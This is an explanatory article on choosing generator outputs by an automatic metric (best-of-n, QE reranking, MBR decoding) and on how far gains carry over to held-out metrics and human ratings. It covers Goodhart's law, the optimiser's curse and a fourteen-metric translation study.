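# Selecting a generator's outputs by one automatic metric, and whether the gains carry over to other measures of quality

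## Choosing one output from many by an automatic score

Most AI systems that write text or draw pictures can respond to the same request in more than one way. A translation system, for example, can render a sentence with different words or in a different order. Developers take advantage of this by having the system (the generator) produce a batch of outputs for one input, computing an automatic quality score for each, and delivering the one with the highest score. This takes extra computing time but doesn't change the generator.

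The score nearly always stands in for what the developer actually wants, such as a translation that a bilingual reader would approve of or an answer that a user would find correct and useful, which no formula can compute. Selecting outputs by the score favors high scores, but testing is needed to establish whether those outputs are also better by other measures and according to human judges.

### Where the candidates come from

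Given an input x, a language model assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible output y, and it builds an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and yields a single output. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial outputs, extends them in parallel, and returns a short list. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so each run can produce a different output. Unrestricted sampling occasionally draws a very improbable token, which can make the rest of the output incoherent, so most practical versions exclude the least probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Image generators typically start from random noise, so a new random seed gives a new picture.

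The candidate pool is the set of outputs collected in this way for one input. The baseline output is what the system would have delivered without selection, usually a greedy, beam-search or single sampled output.

In translation, the most probable output is often not the best one, which is why a separate score may be useful. Fernandes and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, review earlier findings that quality falls when beam search gets very wide, and that the single most probable translation is often the empty string. Their own experiments show that results also depend heavily on how the pool of candidates is generated. Sampling yields more varied candidates than beam search, but with pools from unrestricted sampling, every selection method they tried did much worse than ordinary beam search in most cases. Pools from nucleus sampling or beam search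 gave far better results.

The number of candidates also matters, but more for some sentences than others. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) sampled 1,024 translations of each sentence and tracked how the quality of the selected translation grew with the number of candidates. For one small translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their total improvement by 128 candidates, while the rest kept improving.

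### Three selection rules

Best-of-n is the plainest rule and works for any kind of output:

1. Draw n candidates from the generator for the input x.
2. Compute the score of each candidate.
3. Deliver the candidate with the highest score.

QE reranking is best-of-n for translation. QE stands for quality estimation, the job of judging a translation from the source sentence alone, without a correct translation to compare it with:

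1. Draw n translations of the source sentence.
2. Give each one, together with the source, to a quality-estimation metric.
3. Deliver the translation with the highest estimate.

Both rules need n evaluations. Developers can also combine several scores in a weighted sum, with weights they have tuned on other data.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR decoding, works differently. It needs a metric u that measures how similar a candidate is to a reference, meaning a translation known to be good. No such reference exists for a fresh input, so the other candidates take its place:

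1. Draw n candidates.
2. For each candidate, compute its similarity u to every other candidate and take the average.
3. Deliver the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose the pool holds three translations, and the similarity is 0.8 between the first and second, 0.6 between the first and third, and 0.3 between the second and third. Their average similarities to the other two are 0.7, 0.55 and 0.45, so the first translation is chosen. The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. If the candidates are a fair sample of possible good translations, the most central one has the lowest expected loss. But when most of the pool contains the same mistake, the central candidate will contain it too.

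MBR decoding also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every candidate with every other. For a pool of 1,024 candidates, QE reranking needs 1,024 evaluations, while MBR decoding needs more than a million. Fernandes and colleagues therefore tried a two-stage version, in which a reranker first cuts the pool to a short list and MBR decoding then chooses from it.

### Kinds of score

Lexical metrics measure how much a candidate text overlaps with a reference text. BLEU, the best known in translation, computes what share of the candidate's word sequences (usually of one to four words) also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the candidate is too short. chrF makes a similar comparison using characters, and ROUGE is the usual choice for summaries. These metrics are transparent and take little compute, but they give a correct paraphrase a lower score when it uses words that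 aren't in the reference.

Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict human quality judgments. BLEURT compares a candidate with a reference, and COMET also uses the source sentence. Both agree with human raters on single sentences much better than BLEU does.

COMET needs a reference, while COMET-QE uses only the source and the candidate. According to Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, reference-free metrics have improved a great deal but still trail reference-based ones. A system in use has no reference, so it can select outputs with a reference-based metric only indirectly, for example through MBR decoding.

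Gehrmann's main argument is that reward models do the same job as evaluation metrics. Developers of chat models train these networks on human preferences and then use them to steer further training. Like a metric, a reward model takes in generated content and outputs a number for how good it is. The two differ mostly in scope, since metrics tend to cover one task or one aspect of quality and reward models a broad range. Yet Gehrmann found that citations between the two fields made up fewer than 10% of the papers they cite. He also tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on the hard translation questions of a benchmark for reward models. On English-to-Chinese it picked the better translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. Into English it did clearly worse than GPT-4o (59% against 71% from German and 77% from Chinese). These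 results only partly support the older metric, but the similarity between the two kinds of model doesn't depend on them. The term target metric covers any score used to choose an output, whether a reward model picks a chat answer or a COMET model picks a translation.

### Reading a cross-metric table

A held-out metric is one used to evaluate the chosen outputs but not to choose them. Transfer is the improvement measured by held-out metrics or human judges. It is naturally shown in a table with one row for each metric used to choose and one column for each metric used to evaluate. The numbers here are invented. Metrics A and B are learned from the same human ratings, metric C is lexical, and all columns use a common scale.

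| Chosen by | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline output) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Metric A | 72 | 67 | 59 | 62 |
| Metric B | 68 | 71 | 61 | 64 |
| Metric C | 60 | 61 | 73 | 61 |

Each row shows the effect of one selection method. Selecting by metric A raised A by 12 points, B by 7 and the human rating by 2, but lowered C by 1. A developer who published only the first column would report a gain six times as large as the gain in the human rating.

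Scores on the diagonal, where the same metric chooses and evaluates, are weak evidence of better quality because they would rise even if the metric were worthless. If a metric gave every possible output a fixed random number between 0 and 100, single outputs would average 50 and the best of nine would average 90, with no change in quality. MBR decoding reduces this effect slightly but doesn't remove it, because it chooses by comparing candidates with each other, while the evaluation compares the chosen output with a real reference. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used the same version of COMET to choose outputs by MBR decoding and to evaluate them, and they warn that gains measured this way may not carry over to other metrics.

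The evidence is therefore in the other cells, some of which count for more than others. Metrics A and B were trained on the same ratings and may well overrate the same outputs, so B's 7 points are weaker support than they look. A flat result in column C could mean that nothing improved, or that the better translations used words that the reference lacks. Human ratings are stronger evidence than either, if the raters are careful. Fernandes and colleagues found that reranking by COMET-QE raised COMET on all four of their datasets, yet on English-to-Russian news the average human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25 out of 5.

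The metrics in real tables also seldom share a scale. Readers cannot compare a gain of 0.05 in COMET with a loss of two points in BLEU without a common unit, such as how much each score normally varies between outputs.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about such scores is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the slogan, two of which require only selection. In the regressional variant, the score equals true quality plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise them. In the extremal variant,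 selection reaches unusual cases where the relation between score and quality no longer holds. The other two variants involve someone intervening in the system that produces the score, or an opponent with different aims. The slogan is too strong for the regressional case, where high-scoring candidates are still better than average, but by less than their scores suggest.

### Early history: tuning to BLEU

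Machine translation researchers faced this problem well before neural networks took over the field. The statistical systems of the early 2000s ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, such as how fluent the sentence was and how well its phrases matched the source. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, set the weights to optimise the evaluation score directly. As Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008) summarise it in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, the procedure takes a given set of candidate translations, works out how the total error changes as each weight moves, and picks the best values. It uses the metric to choose a few weights rather than individual outputs, but it still depends on a pool of candidates and a target metric. By the time Neubig and Watanabe surveyed twelve years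 of this research, optimisation for translation accuracy had become fundamental to nearly all statistical systems.

Researchers usually tuned translation systems to BLEU, but newer metrics agreed better with human judgments, which raised the question of whether tuning to one of those would give better translations. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tuned Chinese-to-English and Arabic-to-English systems to many versions of the lexical metrics then in use and scored every system on the other metrics. Three of their Chinese-to-English systems illustrate the results. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. METEOR matches words, including synonyms, and higher is better.

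| Tuned to | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.80 | 76.75 | 43.29 |
| TER | 28.81 | 71.33 | 38.65 |
| METEOR | 30.04 | 84.74 | 44.68 |

Each system did best on its own metric, and the full table showed that gains also spread to metrics of the same family. The BLEU system did best on the other metrics overall. The METEOR system's TER score was very poor, probably because METEOR's standard setting gives far more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding surplus words, and so favours long translations. When Cer and colleagues weighted the two equally, TER fell to 74.94, which was better than the BLEU system's score.

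They then had crowd workers compare pairs of translations of 200 sentences. In Chinese-to-English, the workers preferred the system tuned to BLEU over one tuned to TERp, a refined version of TER, in 57.5% of cases, although earlier studies had found that TERp agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. In Arabic-to-English, the workers preferred the BLEU system over one tuned to a METEOR variant fitted to human rankings in 62% of cases. Most other pairs were close to even. TERp systems also varied considerably between training runs, so a comparison of two particular systems is weaker evidence about the metrics than its p-value suggests. Still, the result went against Och's stated assumption that better evaluation measures lead directly to better translations.

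The advice to tune to BLEU is now outdated, as are the systems it was meant for, but the concern behind it has shifted to learned metrics. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, cited the 2010 result as a sign of BLEU's robustness and argued that learned metrics would be easier to game, because a network with thousands or millions of parameters gives a generator many more ways to raise the score without improving the text. Their argument was about training. Selecting from a fixed pool doesn't teach the generator to exploit the metric, but it can still favour candidates that the metric happens to overrate.

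## What selection alone predicts for other metrics

A developer who only picks the candidate that scores highest on the target metric can calculate the expected change in a held-out metric from the number of candidates, the spread of the target metric's scores, and the covariance of the two metrics. The covariance is positive if the metrics tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A weak or negative covariance may be enough to explain why a held-out metric stays flat or falls in an experiment.

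### The expected change in any other score

Suppose a generator draws n candidates independently for one input. Let M be the target score and H any other score, such as a held-out metric, a human rating or length. Suppose also that M and H are jointly normal across the candidates for that input, so each follows a bell curve and the average H for a given M falls on a straight line.

Start with M. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) averages some number e_n, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.6 for 128. M has its own standard deviation, sd(M), so the chosen candidate beats the average candidate by

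gain in M = e_n × sd(M).

Next, split each candidate's H into a part that follows M and a remainder r:

H = average H + b × (M − average M) + r, where b = Cov(M,H) / Var(M).

For jointly normal scores, r is independent of M and averages zero. The selection rule uses only M, so r still averages zero for the chosen candidate, and H changes by b times the gain in M:

gain in H = e_n × Cov(M,H) / sd(M).

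H therefore rises if its covariance with M is positive, stays flat if it is zero, and falls if it is negative.

The split is a standard result in statistics. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) uses it for a fast search method. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives the same gain for an automatic judge that picks among candidates, in the equivalent form correlation × sd(H) × e_n. When each score is measured in its own standard deviations, H's gain equals M's gain multiplied by their correlation.

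The gain is relative to the average candidate. If a greedy or beam-search output is already better than the average sample, the gain over that output is smaller.

The benefit of adding candidates shrinks quickly as the pool grows. For any positive t, exp(t × e_n) is at most n × exp(t²/2), and setting t = √(2 ln n) gives e_n ≤ √(2 ln n). Going from 16 to 128 candidates means generating eight times as many outputs, but it multiplies every expected gain or loss by less than 1.5. Improving the metric usually helps more than enlarging the pool. If a metric has a correlation of 0.8 with quality, picking from 4 candidates improves quality by 0.82 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the same improvement takes 13 candidates, and with 0.3 it takes about 200.

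Two metrics that both correlate positively with quality can still correlate negatively with each other. If M and H each have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Selecting by M can therefore lower H while quality improves.

### A worked example with sixteen candidates

Let Q be the true quality of a candidate, with variance 1 among the candidates for one input. The target metric is M = Q + e and the held-out metric is H = Q + f. The errors e and f each have variance 1 and are unrelated to Q, but their covariance is 0.5, so H tends to overrate the same candidates that M overrates.

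M has variance 2 and therefore a standard deviation of 1.41. With 16 candidates:

- M rises by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.
- Cov(M,H) is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so H rises by 1.77 × 1.5 / 1.41 = 1.87.
- Cov(M,Q) is 1, so Q rises by 1.77 × 1 / 1.41 = 1.25.

The gain on the target metric is twice the actual improvement, and the gain on the held-out metric is 1.5 times the actual improvement, even though the held-out metric had no part in the choice. If a third property, such as brevity, has a covariance of −0.3 with M because M is slightly higher for long answers, selecting on M lowers that property by 0.37, although nobody selected against it.

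Half the variance of M comes from quality, so half of its gain is a gain in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for a reward model whose score is true quality plus independent normal noise. When the score rises by some amount, expected quality rises by that amount times Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). Because this fraction is always positive, stronger selection under these assumptions widens the gap between score and quality but can't make expected quality fall.

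### Shared error

In the example, H's gain exceeds the gain in Q only because the two metrics' errors are correlated. Changing their covariance and leaving everything else alone gives:

| Covariance of the errors | Gain in H | Gain in Q |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 1 (H is the same as M) | 2.50 | 1.25 |

If H's errors are uncorrelated with the target's, H gives the right answer on average, however noisy it is, because its variance is not in the formula. Noise makes the result for a single input less reliable, but averaging over many inputs removes it. Averaging does not remove shared error, so a crude metric whose errors are unrelated to the target's can be a better check than a refined one that shares the target's training data and blind spots. H can also understate the improvement, as in the first row.

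*The random analyst* (2026) considers someone who searches many candidate results by one criterion and then reports a different quantity. Even if the correlation between the criterion and the error in the reported quantity shrinks towards zero as the data grow, a large enough search will still amplify that error. The effect is small in candidate pools of ordinary size. For example, if M has a correlation of 0.05 with the error in H, picking the best of 1,000 candidates by M inflates H by about 0.16 standard deviations of that error.

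### Correlation within one input

The variances and covariances above are taken across candidates for the same input. Published correlations between metrics are often calculated over a whole dataset, so they also reflect differences between inputs. All metrics tend to score easy sentences higher than hard ones, which raises the overall correlation. This increase is useless for selection, which only compares candidates for the same input.

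The correlation between M and H over a whole dataset can overstate how much selecting by M raises H. As an extreme case, suppose the ease of an input adds the same amount to both scores, with a variance of 4 across inputs, and that among candidates for one input the two scores each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The correlation over the whole dataset is then 4/5 = 0.8, but selecting by M does not raise H. The overall correlation can also understate the gain. If outputs for long inputs get high M scores and low H scores, the overall correlation may be negative even though both metrics rank the candidates for each input the same way.

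The relevant number is the within-prompt correlation, which can be estimated by subtracting from each score the average for its prompt and correlating what is left. It can differ a lot from the overall correlation. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured 0.27 within prompts and 0.47 overall for one AI judge.

### The optimiser's curse

The gap between M and Q also arises in decision analysis, when consultants estimate the value of several options and a manager takes the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the manager should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours options that the consultants happened to overrate.

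*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-step proof. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate minus its true value is at least the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value. That in turn is at least the best option's estimate minus its true value, which averages zero. So, on average, the winner's estimate is at least its true value.

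The expected disappointment depends on how much the options' true values differ. With three equally good options and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.85. It shrinks as the true values move further apart, because errors then change the choice less often. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, it is 0.54. With a spacing of 2, the manager picks the best option 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21. The figures originally printed for these two cases were 0.22 and 0.05, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced to a mistake in a simulation. In the example with 16 candidates, the corresponding figure is 1.25, the amount by which M overstates Q. It would have been 1.77 if all the candidates had been equally good.

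Errors shared equally by all candidates don't affect which one is selected. If a metric overrates every translation of a sentence by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high. If the errors are always the same, the chance is 50% and the expected disappointment disappears. Correlation between the errors of different candidates therefore weakens the optimiser's curse. However, if two metrics make correlated errors on the same candidate, selecting with one and evaluating with the other hides the curse from the evaluator.

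None of this requires normal errors, but the shape of the error distribution affects the size of the winner's curse. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives a limit for errors of any shape, if no two candidates' errors are negatively correlated. For 16 candidates whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest error averages at most 3.75, more than twice the 1.77 for independent normal errors. Errors reach this limit when, for example, one candidate in each pool is hugely overrated and the others are slightly underrated.

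Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and moves it towards the value expected beforehand. In the worked example, this halves the distance between each score and the average, so the forecast for the winner drops from 2.50 to the correct 1.25. The ranking doesn't change, so the developer delivers the same output as before, but with a more realistic estimate of its quality. The correction can change the choice only if some candidates' scores are less reliable than others'.

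### When the relation changes at the top

The only problem so far has been noise, the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone, and calls it the easiest form to beat because Bayesian correction deals with it.

The extremal form is harder to anticipate, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of it. In the first, the metric is a simplified model that fits ordinary cases well, but selection favours cases where the factors it leaves out matter. In the second, the relation between the metric and the goal changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above its design limit. Gao and colleagues give an example for reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data,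 the model may learn that longer is better without limit, and selection will then favour answers longer than anyone wants.

This breaks the assumption of a single slope b in the derivation above. In general, H's gain depends on the average H of candidates whose target scores are as high as the winner's. If the curve relating average H to M flattens at the top, H levels off as n grows. If the curve bends down, a larger pool makes H worse, even though the covariance over all candidates is positive. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true score they saw under strong selection mainly to this mechanism, since normal noise alone couldn't have caused it. They used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true score.

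Developers who want to test for such a bend should check the slope rather than the correlation among the top candidates. That correlation is lower even without a bend, because the top candidates' target scores are so close together. In the worked example, the slope is the same everywhere, but the correlation between M and Q is 0.71 overall and only 0.38 among the top tenth of candidates by M.

The causal and adversarial forms matter more when developers train the generator against the score than when they pick from a fixed pool. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal form with a teacher who coaches pupils in test-taking, which raises their marks on two tests without the learning that the marks used to reflect. For the adversarial form, they use the possibly apocryphal story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

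### Rare but very large errors

Errors that are unrelated to quality can also make it fall if a few of them are very large. Suppose that M equals Q for 98% of candidates, but a glitch adds 10 points to M for the other 2%, at random. As before, Q is normal with variance 1. M and Q then have a respectable-looking correlation of 0.58.

| Candidates | Gain in Q predicted from the correlation | Actual gain in Q |
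|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| 128 | 1.51 | 0.81 |

Small pools do better than the formula predicts, because most contain no glitch and the metric then picks the truly best candidate. A pool of 128 almost always contains at least one, and M picks it whatever its quality. The target score keeps climbing all the while. (With far larger pools Q would rise again, as M began to choose among many candidates with the glitch.)

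The mathematical version of this concerns heavy tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so that extreme values, though rare, are not vanishingly so. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and look at the outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, one of two things happens:

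- If the error has a heavy tail and quality a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of these outputs goes back to the average for all outputs. A very high score is then nearly always due to one enormous error, and selection has achieved nothing.
- If the error's tail is light enough (a normal curve qualifies) and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between the measure and the goal even becomes negative among the highest values of the measure. For normally distributed errors, they find only a weak form of Goodhart's law.

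Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models to see which case applies to real metrics. Starling 7B-alpha's scores were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but their distribution on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. The other model's scores on random strings were roughly normal. On the whole, these results suggest light tails, and light-tailed errors shouldn't make quality fall if they are independent of quality. Since Gao and colleagues did see a fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice the errors depend on quality.

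A small counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows how much that can matter. Quality is standard normal. Outputs within one standard deviation of average quality get a score with normal noise of standard deviation 2, and all others get an exact score. The noise is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of quality, but most very high scores belong to middling outputs with large positive noise. Outputs scoring above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, and those scoring above 3 only 0.34. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because even among the middling outputs the better ones pass a high threshold more often, but with either limit average quality levels off while the score keeps rising.

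### Ties and near-duplicates

Selection also achieves less than the formula predicts if the metric gives many candidates the same score. Suppose a judge passes an answer only if its underlying, normally distributed score is above the median, and ties are broken at random. With 4 candidates, selection raises the underlying score by 0.70 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 if the judge gave finely graded scores. With 16 candidates the gain is 0.80, and adding more does not increase it. Gains in other metrics shrink in the same proportion. Judges that give whole-number marks have the same problem to a lesser degree.

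Lack of variety in the pool has a similar effect. Beam search in particular tends to return near-copies of one sentence, whose scores barely differ. If the target scores of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.75 because the candidates share most of their wording, every expected gain is half what it would be for independent candidates.

Under MBR decoding, variety among the candidates matters in two ways, because they also serve as references. In *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2025) write the squared error of the MBR quality estimate as the average squared error of the individual comparisons minus the spread of those comparisons around their average. Suppose human raters would give a candidate 0.7, and comparisons with two other candidates give 0.5 and 0.8. The average squared error is 0.025 and the spread is 0.0225, so the squared error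 of the averaged estimate is only 0.0025. The two errors nearly cancel, which couldn't happen if the two references were identical. Kamigaito and colleagues also prove that adding samples does not by itself guarantee a better choice, because redundant samples add little information. If the samples are independent given the right answer, the available information never falls as their number grows, but each further sample adds less.

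### How far selection can move the outputs

Researchers often express the strength of selection as a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability, averaged over the delivered outputs. A value of 0 means that selection has not changed the distribution of outputs.

For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. This bound comes from giving each possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. A random candidate is equally likely to have any rank, while the winner's rank has density n × u^(n−1). The divergence between these two rank distributions equals the bound.

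Earlier work, including that of Gao and colleagues, treated this expression as the exact divergence between the outputs themselves. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At best, selection returns the good one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 for n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every output is so improbable that the pool is unlikely to contain duplicates. They also showed that the chosen output beats a fresh sample from the generator, according to the target metric, at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 94% for 16 candidates.

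The divergence in turn limits how much any score can change. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if a score's tails are no heavier than those of a normal curve with standard deviation σ, its average can rise or fall by at most σ × √(2 × KL). For normal scores this limit is not far above what selection achieves on the target metric:

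| Candidates | KL at most | Largest possible change, in standard deviations | Expected gain in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 2.78 | 2.60 |

The same limit holds for a held-out metric and for quality. Mroueh also considers a target metric that differs from true quality by at most ε on every output. His result implies that, with 16 candidates, the gain in quality falls short of the gain in the target metric by at most about 1.6ε. This bound is useful only if ε is small, and a learned metric may be badly wrong about a few outputs, which would make ε large.

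Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, the average score can be made arbitrarily high with an arbitrarily small divergence, by making a few extreme outputs slightly more probable. Best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as probable as before, whatever the tails look like, because it can only return an output that one of the n draws produced. When Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that Starling would score too highly, the highest-scoring one got 2.24, against about 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary answers. But the chat model's probability of writing that string was around e^(−1340), far too small for it ever to turn up in a candidate pool.

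## Translations chosen by fourteen different metrics

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ran an unusually thorough experiment on how much of a gain on one translation metric carries over to others. They chose translations by each of fourteen metrics in turn, scored each set on all fourteen, and had human raters judge some of the results. Earlier work had assumed that any metric not used to choose the translations would evaluate them fairly, but nobody had tested this.

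### The grid

Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 candidate translations of each sentence by epsilon sampling, which excludes every token whose probability is below a fixed threshold. The sentences covered 14 language pairs, from English–German to English–Igbo. Kovacs and colleagues used ten reference-based metrics for MBR decoding and four reference-free ones for QE reranking. The baseline was the greedy translation.

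Here is part of the grid, averaged over the 14 pairs. MetricX is a learned metric from Google, and MetricX-QE is its reference-free version. XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL are large, newer members of the COMET family, and CometKiwi needs no reference. Higher scores are better except for MetricX.

| Chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
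| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.899 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

As expected, every metric had its best score when it had also made the choice.

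Gains also spread to related metrics. One way to put them on a common scale is to divide each gain by the gain that the evaluating metric shows when it chooses for itself. XCOMET-XXL rises by 7.6 points when it chooses. Choosing by CometKiwi23-XXL gives 57% of that gain, choosing by MetricX 42%, by BLEURT 20% and by chrF 4%. (If the baseline were an average sample rather than the greedy output, and the scores were jointly normal, this share would equal the within-prompt correlation of the two metrics.)

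Kovacs and colleagues describe a split between two families of metrics, in which selecting by a learned metric raises other learned metrics and lowers lexical ones, and selecting by a lexical metric does the reverse. The grid supports the first claim better than the second. Choosing by chrF improved 12 of the 14 metrics a little, including all the learned ones. It also raised COMET22, which choosing by MetricX lowered slightly. The family of learned metrics is therefore too broad, since MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi rise together but COMET22 and BLEURT often do not rise with them.

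Choosing by MetricX lowers chrF by 6.9 points, about five times as much as choosing by chrF can raise it. Choosing by chrF does not worsen the MetricX score. Correlation is symmetric, so a strong negative correlation between the two metrics is unlikely to explain this difference. More probably, the greedy translation starts with unusually high word overlap because it uses the most common wording, and almost any sampled candidate overlaps less. The grid has no row for a random sample, which would have settled the matter.

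### The human ratings

The raters judged translations of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese into English, and English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam. They used MQM (multidimensional quality metrics), in which a rater marks every error with its type and severity, and the weighted errors add up to a score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. The "other" column covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats.

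| Chosen by | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| MetricX-QE, then MetricX | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| Broad ensemble | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| Broad ensemble without lexical metrics | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.28 |
| Human reference | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.80 |

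Choosing translations by MetricX cut their MetricX score by more than half, but the raters found no improvement. The difference between the raters' scores, 1.52 and 1.59, is small enough to be chance. The translations chosen by MetricX-QE were significantly worse than the greedy ones.

Results varied by language pair. Choosing translations by MetricX raised the error score from 2.56 to 3.15 for Chinese into English, but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.70 for English into Hindi. For two of the pairs, the raters also judged translations chosen by three COMET metrics. Those chosen by CometKiwi23-XXL were significantly worse than greedy decoding for the pair into German, and those chosen by XCOMET-XXL were significantly worse for the pair from Chinese. Translations chosen by COMET22 were close to greedy decoding in quality for both pairs.

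Held-out metrics would have misled a developer here. All the tested versions of XCOMET and CometKiwi scored the translations chosen by MetricX-QE above the greedy translations. COMET22 and BLEURT scored them below, as the raters did, but a developer without human ratings would have had no reason to trust those two over the others. XCOMET-XXL, which wasn't used in either selection, also scored the translations chosen by MetricX slightly above those chosen by the broad ensemble (85.5 against 85.2), while the raters clearly preferred the ensemble's. The automatic scores cover more languages than the ratings, so the comparison isn't exact.

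### Fluent but inaccurate

Translations chosen with MetricX had fewer style and terminology errors than the greedy translations, about as many fluency errors, and more accuracy errors. From Chinese into English, the accuracy error score rose from 1.72 to 2.57. The significance tests cover only the totals, so the breakdown by error type is less certain than the overall result.

In one Chinese example, a buyer phones to ask whether an order has gone out. The seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL picked a fluent English translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy errors, but MetricX scored it much better than the correct greedy translation (0.259 against 0.659, where lower is better). COMET22 and CometKiwi23-XXL rated it worse than the greedy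 translation.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding with MetricX favours fluent mistakes that many candidates share, because the metric doesn't use the source sentence. That can't be the whole explanation, since MetricX-QE does use the source, and the translations selected with it had even more accuracy errors.

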